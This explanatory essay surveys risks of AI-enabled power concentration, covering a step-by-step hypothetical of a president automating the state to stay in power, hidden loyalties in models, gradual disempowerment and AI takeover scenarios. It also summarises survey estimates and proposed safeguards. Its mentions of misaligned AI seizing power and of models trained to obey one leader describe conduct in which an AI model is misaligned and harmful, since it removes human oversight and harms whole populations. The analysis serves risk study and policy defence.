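If AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, the largest AI company could have enough computing power in 2030 to run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers. This range follows from an estimate, used by Davidson and colleagues, that the company will be able to perform about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The company could instead run a tenth as many workers at ten times human speed. Working 24 hours a day instead of eight, each would do 30 days of human thinking in a day.

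The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. Its leaders had to persuade those people that the work was worth doing, or at least acceptable, whereas someone with a million AI workers might not have to persuade anybody.

A few companies already control most of the AI hardware such a group would need. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing power. But these companies are separate from one another and from most governments. A group that didn't control them could lose access to chips or computers if they refused to help.

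Access to the most capable models could narrow further inside an AI company. Employees now use new models months before the public does, because they need them for their research. If AI systems did the research, the company could dismiss most of its researchers, and only a few executives might know what the latest model could do. Officials or executives could also restrict access to a dangerous model to protect the public and then keep the model for themselves.

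### How an elected leader could automate the state

In this hypothetical case, a popular president wins an election by promising cheaper and faster government. The table lists the president's steps, from buying software to staying in office illegally.

| What the president does | Who could refuse when people did the work | Who can refuse as AI takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Buys AI systems to replace most officials | Parliament, the courts, ministers, unions and the officials themselves | The same people, because AI has not replaced them yet |
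| 2. Tells the supplier to make the systems put presidential orders first | Officials throughout the government, who each had to judge whether an order was lawful | The supplier and its engineers, and parliament and the courts if they find out |
| 3. Orders investigations of political opponents | Inspectors and prosecutors, who could resign or tell a journalist | Judges when a case reaches them, but hardly anyone inside the ministries |
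| 4. Replaces much of the police and army with drones and robots | Parliament, generals and ordinary soldiers | Parliament and the generals, until the machines are in service |
| 5. Loses an election and stays in office | Election officials, judges, and the police and soldiers who would enforce their decisions | Election officials and judges, but only the remaining human units could enforce their decisions |
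| 6. Sends forces against protesters and strikers | Soldiers, police and workers in essential services | The remaining human units, and workers whose jobs AI can't do |

The third step may not require an illegal order. Governments often lack the staff to use their powers fully. A tax office that can examine only a few hundred returns closely might use AI to examine every return, but pursue only the errors made by the president's opponents.

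Officials who refuse such orders can also warn everyone else. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, and so did his deputy. The next official in line carried out the order, but the resignations caused a public outcry, and Nixon left office within ten months. If software had processed the dismissal, there would have been no resignations to alarm the public.

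The president's opponents are best able to resist during the first two steps, when there is the least evidence against the president. Replacing officials with software may be legal and popular, and an instruction telling the software whose orders come first can look like a technical detail. By the fifth step the president's intent is obvious, but the people who could have enforced a court's decision have lost their jobs.

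After the coup, the president might not need the allies who helped. Today's autocrats have to keep generals and party leaders on their side, which gives these supporters some power over them. Davidson and colleagues expect that a ruler with enough AI workers could replace even close allies, and that such a government could be unusually stable.

### How likely is it, and who would do it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post from Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance of both would get an overall chance of about 7%.

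The 23% estimate rests on one author's judgement. It combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so the model can make them consistent but not more accurate. The ranges around the figures are wide. The ranking of the routes is more useful because readers can judge the reasons for it themselves.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. One of the two largest risks is that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler already faces few checks at home and would mainly have to defeat rivals abroad. The other is that the head of a democratic government works with a leading AI company to seize power. The leader needs the company's AI, and the company needs the leader's legal authority and army.

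Routes through the leaders of AI companies add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. Nonplus considers them less likely mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which could notice the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

Anthropic's head had already discussed similar dangers in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). He imagined AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and considered who might use it to seize power. He worried most about the Chinese Communist Party. He also included democratic governments and AI companies, though he found it awkward to say this as the head of one. He did not present any of the essay's risks as certain or even likely.

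80,000 Hours points out that no single institution makes all the important decisions today, not even the most powerful government. After a coup in one country, a group of 25 people would still have to dominate other countries to control the future. They would be better placed to do that if they ruled the country with the best AI. They might then keep other countries from developing AI of their own, build weapons those countries could not resist, or make their own economy grow much faster. A coup in a country far behind in AI would be a disaster for its people but would leave the rest of the world free.

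### Would governments or rivals stop it?

Governments can tax companies, break them up and arrest their leaders. The disputes of 2026 suggest that even a very rich AI company remains subject to the American state on security matters. But Davidson and colleagues argue that a government might act too late, because competition cases often take years and companies don't have to tell the public what their unreleased models can do. In one of their scenarios, a company's AI makes years of technical progress in months. The company builds factories and robots, and when the government tries to break it up, its leader orders the robots to make armed drones.

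In that scenario, a great deal of industry must appear before officials react, so the objection is fairly strong if the company acts alone. It is much weaker if the head of government is the company's partner, because parliament and the courts would then have to stop both of them without help from the ministries that normally enforce the law.

Rivals could also use AI to defend themselves. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. She observed in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another. Ordinary people can use AI too. *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, a September 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, acknowledges that AI has become a crucial tool of repression but adds that it also helps activists organise and makes it harder for autocrats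 to hide corruption.

A lead of a few months would matter much more during an intelligence explosion. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI automates all AI research, better software alone brings as much progress as the previous three years. A company four months behind would then be three years behind in capability, which could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. Even without such a leap, rivals can stop a coup only if they are in a position to act. A Chinese company with an excellent model can't enforce an American court's ruling, and foreign governments might welcome a coup that weakened a competitor. Wider access to AI therefore helps most if it includes parliament, the courts and the opposition in the country where a coup might happen.

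### Would robots be ready, and would they obey?

Robots and weapons may take much longer to arrive than capable software because they have to be manufactured, and the US military in particular adopts new technology slowly. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but they accept that robots able to match people at all tasks need major technical progress.

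A plotter wouldn't have to automate the whole army. The coups in Gabon, Dahomey and Ghana needed only a small force and enough confusion or fear to keep other troops away. AI could add to the confusion. In another of the report's scenarios, officers hack a system that most of the military uses for advice and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support. A leader could also weaken elections and courts over several years, mainly with software in government offices.

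Slow progress in robotics therefore protects more against a sudden military coup than against a president who gradually removes checks. But even such a president may eventually have to use force against a crowd, as in the last step of the example, and if that still requires human soldiers, they can refuse.

AI systems might refuse as well. If every copy of a model refused an order to ignore an election result, a plotter could lose an entire workforce at once. This would be a stronger barrier than human refusal, because the plotter couldn't dismiss the few who objected and carry on with the rest.

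An AI system could refuse to help a small group seize power, but people decide how to train it. AI companies keep versions with few restrictions for their own research, and a leader might demand one of those. A leader could also give a system false information or exploit a legal loophole that no human officer would take seriously. Military commanders may not want weapons that judge for themselves whether an order is lawful. Someone therefore has to build and protect the safeguard of AI refusal, and it would have to cover every capable supplier. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, the military still had other models to use.

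### Safeguards

Davidson and colleagues recommend putting protections in place before AI can substantially help with a coup. Developers should train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone create hidden loyalties. Governments should put similar rules in their contracts for buying AI. Neither developers nor governments should let one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. For example, an order to use a large force might need approval from several senior officers, and a court might be able to veto it.

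Other measures would make the rules harder to evade. Independent auditors could examine a model and its training data for hidden loyalties. Companies could divide the work on a model among several teams, require more than one person to approve changes, and keep records of how executives use the strongest systems. Militaries could buy from several developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's model would not affect every weapon. Buying from several developers would help less if they all used the same company's AI to design their models.

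Several institutions also need access to good AI. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that checks and balances had developed over centuries "to work at human speeds". A parliamentary committee that takes six months to investigate a ministry can't keep up if the ministry changes its methods every week. The committee might keep up if it had AI as good as the ministry's.

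Some of these measures conflict with other kinds of safety. A model that can break into military computers is dangerous if everyone has it, but if only a president and a few officials have it, they could use it for a coup. When it would be unsafe to release such abilities to the public, Davidson and colleagues suggest sharing them with auditors and more than one branch of government. A single national AI project might be easier to protect from spies and terrorists, but whoever ran it would have no domestic rival. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless it is needed to reduce other risks.

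A determined leader could remove many of these protections. But the protections could still prevent a coup by someone who never set out to stage one and might be tempted by an obedient army and a good plan. Removing them would also alert other people and might harm powerful groups. Even ambitious leaders have a reason to support safeguards now, because they don't know whether they would win or end up under somebody else's control.

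By late 2026 the United States had adopted a much weaker arrangement. At a White House lunch on 29 September, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment that recommends internal controls, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and makes no public authority responsible for receiving reports or punishing violations. If a future president and a company head planned a coup together, the agreement would give a board that discovered the plan no independent body to report it to.

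## How people could lose influence without anyone seizing power

People could lose control of their societies without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen through ordinary decisions. For example, a bank might replace its loan officers with AI, or a teenager might start taking problems to a chatbot instead of an aunt. Each choice may be sensible for whoever makes it, and the AI may do exactly what they want. Kulveit and colleagues think that enough such choices could leave humanity permanently unable to steer its future.

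Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and participation.
2. AI can increasingly supply what people now supply.
3. Competition punishes companies and countries that go on using people when AI is cheaper or better.
4. People who lose influence in one area are less able to defend it in the others.
5. So people could lose nearly all their influence and have no way to get it back.

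People influence governments and companies deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. But they also have influence because these institutions need them. A supermarket that treats its staff badly enough will run out of staff, even if no law protects workers. Kulveit and colleagues think this influence is easy to overlook because no large society has ever managed without human work.

The fourth premise matters because people usually expect one part of society to correct another. Suppose the largest employer in a town replaces its workers with AI. The workers have less money to give to a union or a political party. The local newspaper loses subscribers and fills its pages with AI-written articles. When the council considers a new tax on the company, it hears mainly from the company.

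Culture also depends on people now, because songs and ideas spread only if people pass them on. AI could come to write most of what people read and keep many of them company. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for early harm of this kind in real chatbot conversations, checking whether the assistant leaves users with a distorted view of reality, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. The paper does not count taking a chatbot's advice as harmful in itself. It also expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before AI working alone, so those who can't use AI well may lose influence first.

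People often delegate tasks without losing power, because they keep ways to change the instructions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic means of restoring it. The first four premises make a loss of influence plausible, but the claim that it would be permanent needs more support.

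### What a state needs from its citizens

In 1629 King Charles I of England dismissed Parliament, and for eleven years he raised money in ways that did not need its consent. He called a new Parliament in 1640 because he needed more money for a war against the Scots, but its members would not grant the money until he had dealt with their complaints.

Modern governments also depend on their citizens' money. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $60 billion of it from taxes on wages. AI then makes the economy much larger, and the government collects $600 billion a year, but wage taxes still bring in only $60 billion. Their share of revenue has fallen from 60% to 10%. These figures are only illustrative.

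Wages have not fallen in this example, but strikes have become much weaker. Before the change, a year-long strike by half of all workers would have cost the government 30% of its revenue in lost wage taxes alone, and would have closed many of the businesses that paid the other taxes. After the change, the same strike would cost it only 5%, and most businesses would keep running. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of loss relative disempowerment, because people can be as rich as before and still have less say. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their own needs, perhaps because companies run by AI outbid them for land and energy.

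*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on what governments and companies gain by investing in people. Suppose it costs a state $100,000 to educate a child, and the education raises the child's lifetime earnings by $500,000. If the state taxes earnings at 30%, it gets back $150,000, a profit of $50,000. If AI does most skilled work and education adds only $100,000 to earnings, the state gets back $30,000 and loses $70,000. Even if parents still wanted human teachers, Drago and Laine doubt that this would keep schools open, because the state would have lost its financial reason to pay for them.

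Besides money, a government needs people to staff its offices and police its streets, and they can refuse. If AI did this work too, citizens could still withhold their votes, their willing obedience and the last 10% of revenue. Votes would be the most valuable of these, provided that losing an election still forced a government out. In a country with human police and officials, voters could remain powerful even if they paid hardly any tax.

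Pensioners are good evidence that people can keep political influence without doing much paid work. Democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because so many of them vote. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves and would resent cuts to pensions. No democracy has yet had a population in which nearly everyone was in the position of a pensioner.

### The comparison with oil states

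The nearest existing cases are rentier states, which get much of their revenue from natural resources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens' work. Many scholars think this makes governments less accountable, a problem they call the political resource curse. Drago and Laine named the "intelligence curse" after the resource curse.

Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. Many countries without oil also became more democratic, so the researchers compared the oil producers with the general trend. After 15 years, the producers' democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points more than the trend, and by about 20 points more among the larger producers. This is what we would expect if dependence on oil helps rulers avoid democracy.

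Haber and Menaldo reached a different conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing oil states with other states can mislead, because a country may have been undemocratic for reasons that predate its oil industry. So they followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to undermine democracy.

Andersen and Ross reexamined the same data in *The big oil change* (2014). They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but found a pronounced resource curse from about 1980. Their explanation was that in the 1970s governments in developing countries gained control of oil profits they had not been able to capture before. On this account, oil can weaken democracy only when the government receives the money from it.

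*Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, proposes that governments pass a "token tax" on the use of AI models while they still have reasons to care about citizens. The tax could pay for schools and benefits when taxes on wages no longer can. But it would make the government depend on AI for revenue, much as Saudi Arabia depends on oil. The tax would protect citizens only if they kept control over how the government spent the money.

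Researchers have also tested whether taxation itself makes people demand more from a government. Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* describes an experiment in a large Congolese city, where the government randomly chose which of 356 neighbourhoods would face a new property tax collection campaign. Where the campaign ran, 11.6% of owners paid, compared with 0.1% elsewhere. Residents of the campaign neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%. Since most owners still did not pay, being asked for money may have been enough to make people want a say in government.

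Experiments in Ghana and Uganda suggest otherwise. Participants could sign petitions and donate money to support scrutiny of public spending, and roughly half did, according to *Taxation without Representation?* (2017). They were no more likely to do so for tax revenue than for oil revenue or foreign aid. The published version, *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), suggests that people may feel they own all of this money. *Owning It* found that people who felt more ownership of public money demanded more accountability. Citizens who regarded the profits of AI as partly theirs might therefore demand accountability for how those profits are used.

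All three sets of experiments measured what citizens demanded, not whether the government had to listen. Drago and Laine address that question more directly by comparing Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both had natural resource income of slightly above $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research that found fear of revolt had pushed Oman and most of the Gulf monarchies to look after their people. They doubt this fear would have the same effect on a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

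Norway is the most hopeful case. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 for each citizen. Today's rich democracies would likewise enter a transition to advanced AI with elections and courts in place. But Norway still needs human workers, soldiers and officials. If AI replaced them, a government could become far more independent of its people than any oil state has been.

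Drago and Laine suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on companies. In 2022 that share averaged 11.5% across the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the company share in rich countries rose to such levels, it would be an early sign that their governments were coming to depend less on people.

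### Slow collapse and backlash

Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that may keep working very efficiently while they stop serving people. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh instead describes a slow decline in which AI causes many smaller harms that wear down a society's ability to cope, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. The harms include manipulation, weaker security, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. For example, years of faked videos might teach people to ignore official warnings while cyberattacks weaken hospitals. A pandemic that the country could once have survived might then be too much for it.

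The two dangers require different precautions. Spare hospital capacity and reliable news sources would help a society avoid the collapse Kasirzadeh describes. They would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment, because a society can recover well from every shock and still ignore what its people want.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička objects that both accounts make people too passive. Both include feedback that makes the damage worse, but neither includes negative feedback, in which the damage provokes a reaction that slows AI down. Jedlička finds that Kasirzadeh's account has no mechanism of interpretation, by which people respond to what they believe is happening, as when customers ruin a sound bank because they think it is about to fail. A society that believed AI was wearing it down might change course before it collapsed. Jedlička finds that the account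 by Kulveit and colleagues mainly lacks organised resistance, since they assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain a revolt. They also expect disempowerment to be global, although the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions and are adopting AI under different rules.

Jedlička calls the missing possibility a "social singularity", a point at which the mere expectation of extremely powerful AI changes society enough to change the course of AI. Some resistance has already begun. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won rules on the use of AI, and American voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot on them in November 2026. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than earlier generations of workers.

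This is a serious gap in the argument, but resistance does not always work. When English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, Parliament made the offence punishable by death, and troops helped crush the movement. The Hollywood writers did much better because the studios still needed their scripts. People can resist most effectively while others depend on them, so a backlash before AI replaces most workers has a far better chance of success than one afterwards. Jedlička does not rule out disempowerment, and accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen those already in charge.

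### Ownership, law and new work

Even if AI did all the work, people could still own the companies and vote on how to share the profits. This could preserve the influence of people who own a great deal, but many people own almost nothing, and shareholders' rights depend on the state's willingness to enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues warn against counting on the state to protect people from changes in the economy, because those who gain economic power can use it to influence the state.

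Competition could also reduce what owners get from their property. Imagine two AI-run funds that each earn 10% a year. One pays half of this to its human owners and grows at 5%, while the other reinvests everything. After 30 years, the second fund is about four times as large as the first and has that much more influence over what the economy produces. The second fund's owners have lost nothing if they can order it to start paying them. They would be disempowered only if the order no longer worked, or if no owner ever dared to give it for fear of falling behind.

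If some owners keep control while everyone else loses it, the result is closer to a concentration of power than to humanity losing power. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) considers a future in which AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, treats this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very damaging outcome, and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

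Laws could require people to make certain decisions. The European Union already gives people some protection against important decisions that software makes entirely by itself. But under such laws, a person can still approve hundreds of decisions a day without understanding any of them. A country that insisted on real human judgement would work more slowly and might fall behind countries that did not.

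Still, competition does not always defeat such laws. In 1833 Britain banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, although cheap child labour helped mill owners compete, and its industry kept growing for decades. A law requiring human decisions would be harder to keep if waiting for a person to decide could lose a war. The third premise is therefore more convincing for defence than for courts or schools.

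People may also find new kinds of work, as they did after earlier inventions. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the American economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. Much of the growth would be in healthcare, construction and management. The report also estimates that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and that only about one in seven workers could do so with little or no retraining.

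That forecast is a reason to doubt that people will lose their economic value by the mid-2030s, but it doesn't settle whether they will lose it later. After earlier inventions, people moved to tasks that machines could not do. An AI system able to learn nearly any task could learn the new ones too. People would then be left with jobs in which customers want a human, such as childcare, and it is unclear whether those jobs would give them much bargaining power.

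### The missing office jobs

American offices may show the first signs of AI replacing people. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report on white-collar jobs published in November 2026 by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. According to the report, the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall mostly to employers not hiring people, rather than dismissing them.

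These findings do not show that AI is the cause. The researchers say that higher interest rates may have contributed, and that companies hired far too many people during the pandemic and have been correcting this since. In February, the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dated the start of job losses in the main white-collar industries to late 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year, so AI can hardly have started the decline, though it may be prolonging it. About 800,000 of the 1.5 million jobs count as missing only when compared with a trend that might have slowed anyway.

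The best clue that AI plays a part comes from job advertisements. In the year to June 2026, the share of advertisements that were for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Those industries may also differ from others in ways besides their use of AI. Researchers could learn more by comparing similar companies that adopted AI at different times.

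Even if AI caused the whole gap, Americans would be far from disempowered, since total employment rose by about 3.7 million over the period. But slow hiring might make resistance harder to organise. Workers who are laid off at the same time can protest together, whereas people who were never hired may not know that AI is the reason.

### Keeping the title and losing the power

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people still vote and hold office, but power has moved to automated processes that don't depend on them. Each time an institution bypasses people, they lose some of the expertise they would need to challenge the next decision.

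An order to stop using AI could fail even if nobody opposed it and the AI did nothing to resist. For example, a minister might order the benefits office to stop using AI, and the officials might obey. But if nobody remembered how to do the work, millions of people would go unpaid, and the minister might withdraw the order within a week.

Something similar can happen without AI. In September 2022 the British government under Liz Truss announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Investors sold government bonds, and within four weeks a new finance minister had cancelled nearly all the cuts. The government still had some power, because it could have chosen a different budget. An incumbent loses power in the sense used here when hardly any alternative would work for most of the decisions that come with the job.

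Loss of influence without a seizure of power is the hardest case for the reinforcement view. A coup produces a visible new ruler, but here the same ministers and company heads stay in place, with larger budgets and better software. A study like those of American city halls in the 1970s would probably find that AI had strengthened them, because it would compare officials with one another without testing whether any of them could still change course. The company that supplied the AI would hold the power if it could dictate terms to the minister, but perhaps nobody would if the company were just as dependent on its own systems.

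Defenders of the reinforcement view can reply that incumbents will take steps to keep their power. A minister could retain some human experts, or switch the AI off for a few days each year to check that the office can manage without it. But the drawbacks of these precautions are immediate, while the benefits may come long after the minister has left office. A minister who expects to serve two years has little reason to take them, even if all ministers would be better off if everyone did.

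## Where the positions conflict and where they can be combined

Positions that predict very different futures, such as gradual disempowerment and the reinforcement view, can fit the same evidence for years. The table compares five positions. It lists Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as normal technology separately from the reinforcement view because their view is mainly about how fast AI changes society, while the reinforcement view is about who gains.

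| Position | How capable will AI become? | Does it have aims of its own? | How fast do institutions adapt? | Who ends up deciding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as normal technology | Very useful, but not beyond people who use it | None that people can't control | Slowly, over decades, which also slows AI's effects | People, through existing and reformed institutions |
| Reinforcement view | Useful enough to strengthen its owners | No | Incumbents fit AI to the goals they already have | Incumbents |
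| Seizure by a small group | Better than top experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design, and able to replace soldiers and officials | None that conflict with the leader's | Courts and parliaments adapt too slowly | A very small group |
| Gradual disempowerment | Good and cheap enough to replace people in most work | Not necessarily | They adopt AI quickly and protect human influence slowly | Perhaps nobody |
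| AI takeover | Able to defeat or outwit everyone else | Yes | Too slowly to correct the AI in time | AI systems |

The question about institutions concerns both how quickly companies, ministries and armies adopt AI and how quickly parliaments and courts control its use. Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on slow adoption to protect people, while Davidson and colleagues fear that slow control will leave people exposed. Both could be right if a country adopts AI slowly but regulates it even more slowly, for example if its army takes 20 years to buy robots and its parliament takes 25 years to regulate them.

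### Which positions contradict each other

Two predictions conflict only if they are about the same decisions at the same time. For example, incumbents could stay in charge until 2035 and then lose control to AI systems in 2045. Someone who expects this agrees with the reinforcement view about the next decade and with MIRI about the one after.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI, which contradicts MIRI's expectation that people will lose it. But their idea of AI as normal technology fits easily with the view that AI reinforces existing power, because a technology can spread slowly and stay under human control while strengthening landlords relative to tenants.

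Whether the reinforcement view conflicts with the fear that a small group will use AI to seize power depends on who is in the group. If outsiders seize power, incumbents lose it, which contradicts the reinforcement view. If a president uses AI to ignore parliament and the courts, the reinforcement view is right about the president but wrong about the other two incumbents. The reinforcement view also conflicts with gradual disempowerment over whether incumbents could still change course if they tried.

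A small group's seizure of power and an AI takeover both require extremely capable AI, but the AI obeys the group only in the first. They can't both be the final outcome, though the first could lead to the second. A commenter on the report by Davidson and colleagues argues that anyone who attempted a coup with AI would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power. This is plausible, because the plotter would have to put AI in charge of weapons and ministries and get rid of people who might interfere. The same commenter notes that a successful coup would also be some evidence that the AI systems were aligned, since they would have handed power to the person who gave the orders.

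Gradual disempowerment and AI takeover differ partly in pace. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* quotes an author of *Gradual Disempowerment* who thinks AI could disempower and kill everyone, either quickly through a rogue system or more gradually, and who considers this outcome possibly "more likely than not". A gradual loss of influence may also end differently from a takeover, with nobody in control, not even an AI system.

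Someone can worry about several mutually exclusive outcomes at once. For example, they can give AI takeover a 10% chance and seizure of power by a small group a 15% chance, and still expect incumbents to keep power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats misalignment, harmful use, organisational failure and competition as separate routes to disaster that can affect one another. Blocking one route lowers the overall risk only if people don't take another instead.

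### What people disagree about when they argue

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' public statements into three groups. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Supporters of the extinction doctrine expect people to lose control of superintelligence and then die out or permanently lose power. Supporters of the replacement doctrine, a looser group of views, expect AI to take over much of the work people do now without overturning the existing economic and political order.

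The first two groups largely agree that superintelligence may come soon and that AI will speed up AI research, but they disagree about whether a superintelligence's operators can keep control of it. The third group expects slower progress, so for them this question hardly arises.

More than one of these groups fears concentrated power. Amadori and colleagues mention "snap coups" by whoever controls a superintelligence under the dominance doctrine, and a slower concentration of wealth under the replacement doctrine. Two people who both say AI will give a few people too much power may therefore expect very different things from the technology.

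In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to find exactly where arguments about AI diverge. They used language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme, released between April 2018 and March 2026. For each conclusion a guest reached about AI's risks, the models listed the premises, including unstated ones, and labelled each as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. Two models did this separately, and a third combined their results. Two people then checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196.

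The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, even if the speakers had never met, and traced each disagreement to its root. Causal claims made up 40% of these roots and forecasts 26%, both well above their share of all premises. Facts made up 19% and value judgements 11%, both below their share.

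Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether having many good AI systems could make it possible to recover from the failure of a bad one. More research could narrow both disagreements, though perhaps not in time.

Three of the arguments in the study are about who would be dangerous:

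| Argument | Times made | Speakers | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | 14 | 12 | Pessimistic |
| A few organisations or states use AI for authoritarian control | 7 | 7 | Pessimistic |
| The danger is people misusing AI, not AI acting on its own | 8 | 8 | Optimistic |

The argument about human misuse counts as optimistic because these guests gave it as a reason to doubt that AI itself threatens humanity's existence. Two guests could both fear a dictator with AI and still be counted on opposite sides, if one thought misuse was the danger instead of autonomous AI and the other thought both were dangers. Evidence that people misuse AI can't settle this disagreement, because both sides already accept that people do.

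The counts measure how often guests on one podcast made each argument, not how many experts agree with it. One guest can make several of the arguments.

### What the surveys asked

Surveys are a better guide to how common these opinions are, but their questions differ widely. In 2023, researchers asked 2,778 people who work on AI about extinction in several ways. One version, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because some gave much higher numbers. The question set no deadline and covered disasters that people cause with AI as well as AI takeover.

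Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly different version of the question, and their mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are probably already interested in the danger. The audience also answered more than two years after the researchers did, when AI was considerably more capable.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may change their answers. The experts estimated how likely each risk was within five years to cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

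The experts estimated an 18% chance that "power centralization" would cause a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as before, and about a 17% chance that misalignment would. With practical, cost-effective precautions, these estimates fell to 11% and 9%. Power centralization was among the three most worrying risks for 23.5% of the experts, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. One participant explained that the companies developing AI are often also the best placed to profit from it, which technical measures alone can hardly change.

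These results suggest that experts take concentrated power about as seriously as misalignment. But the survey defined power centralisation to include an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so the term covered much more than a few people controlling nearly everyone. The experts also estimated severity only for risks within their own expertise, and people who study a danger may be inclined to think it serious.

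The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used a much higher threshold. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, members of the public and forecasters with strong records how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid until 2030, and at 0.08% and 2% if progress is slow.

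An estimate of 1% by 2030 is compatible with the Delphi study's 17% and 18% because the institute's definition of catastrophe requires about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study's requires a million, or none if the financial losses are large enough. The institute's question also excludes an AI takeover that kills nobody.

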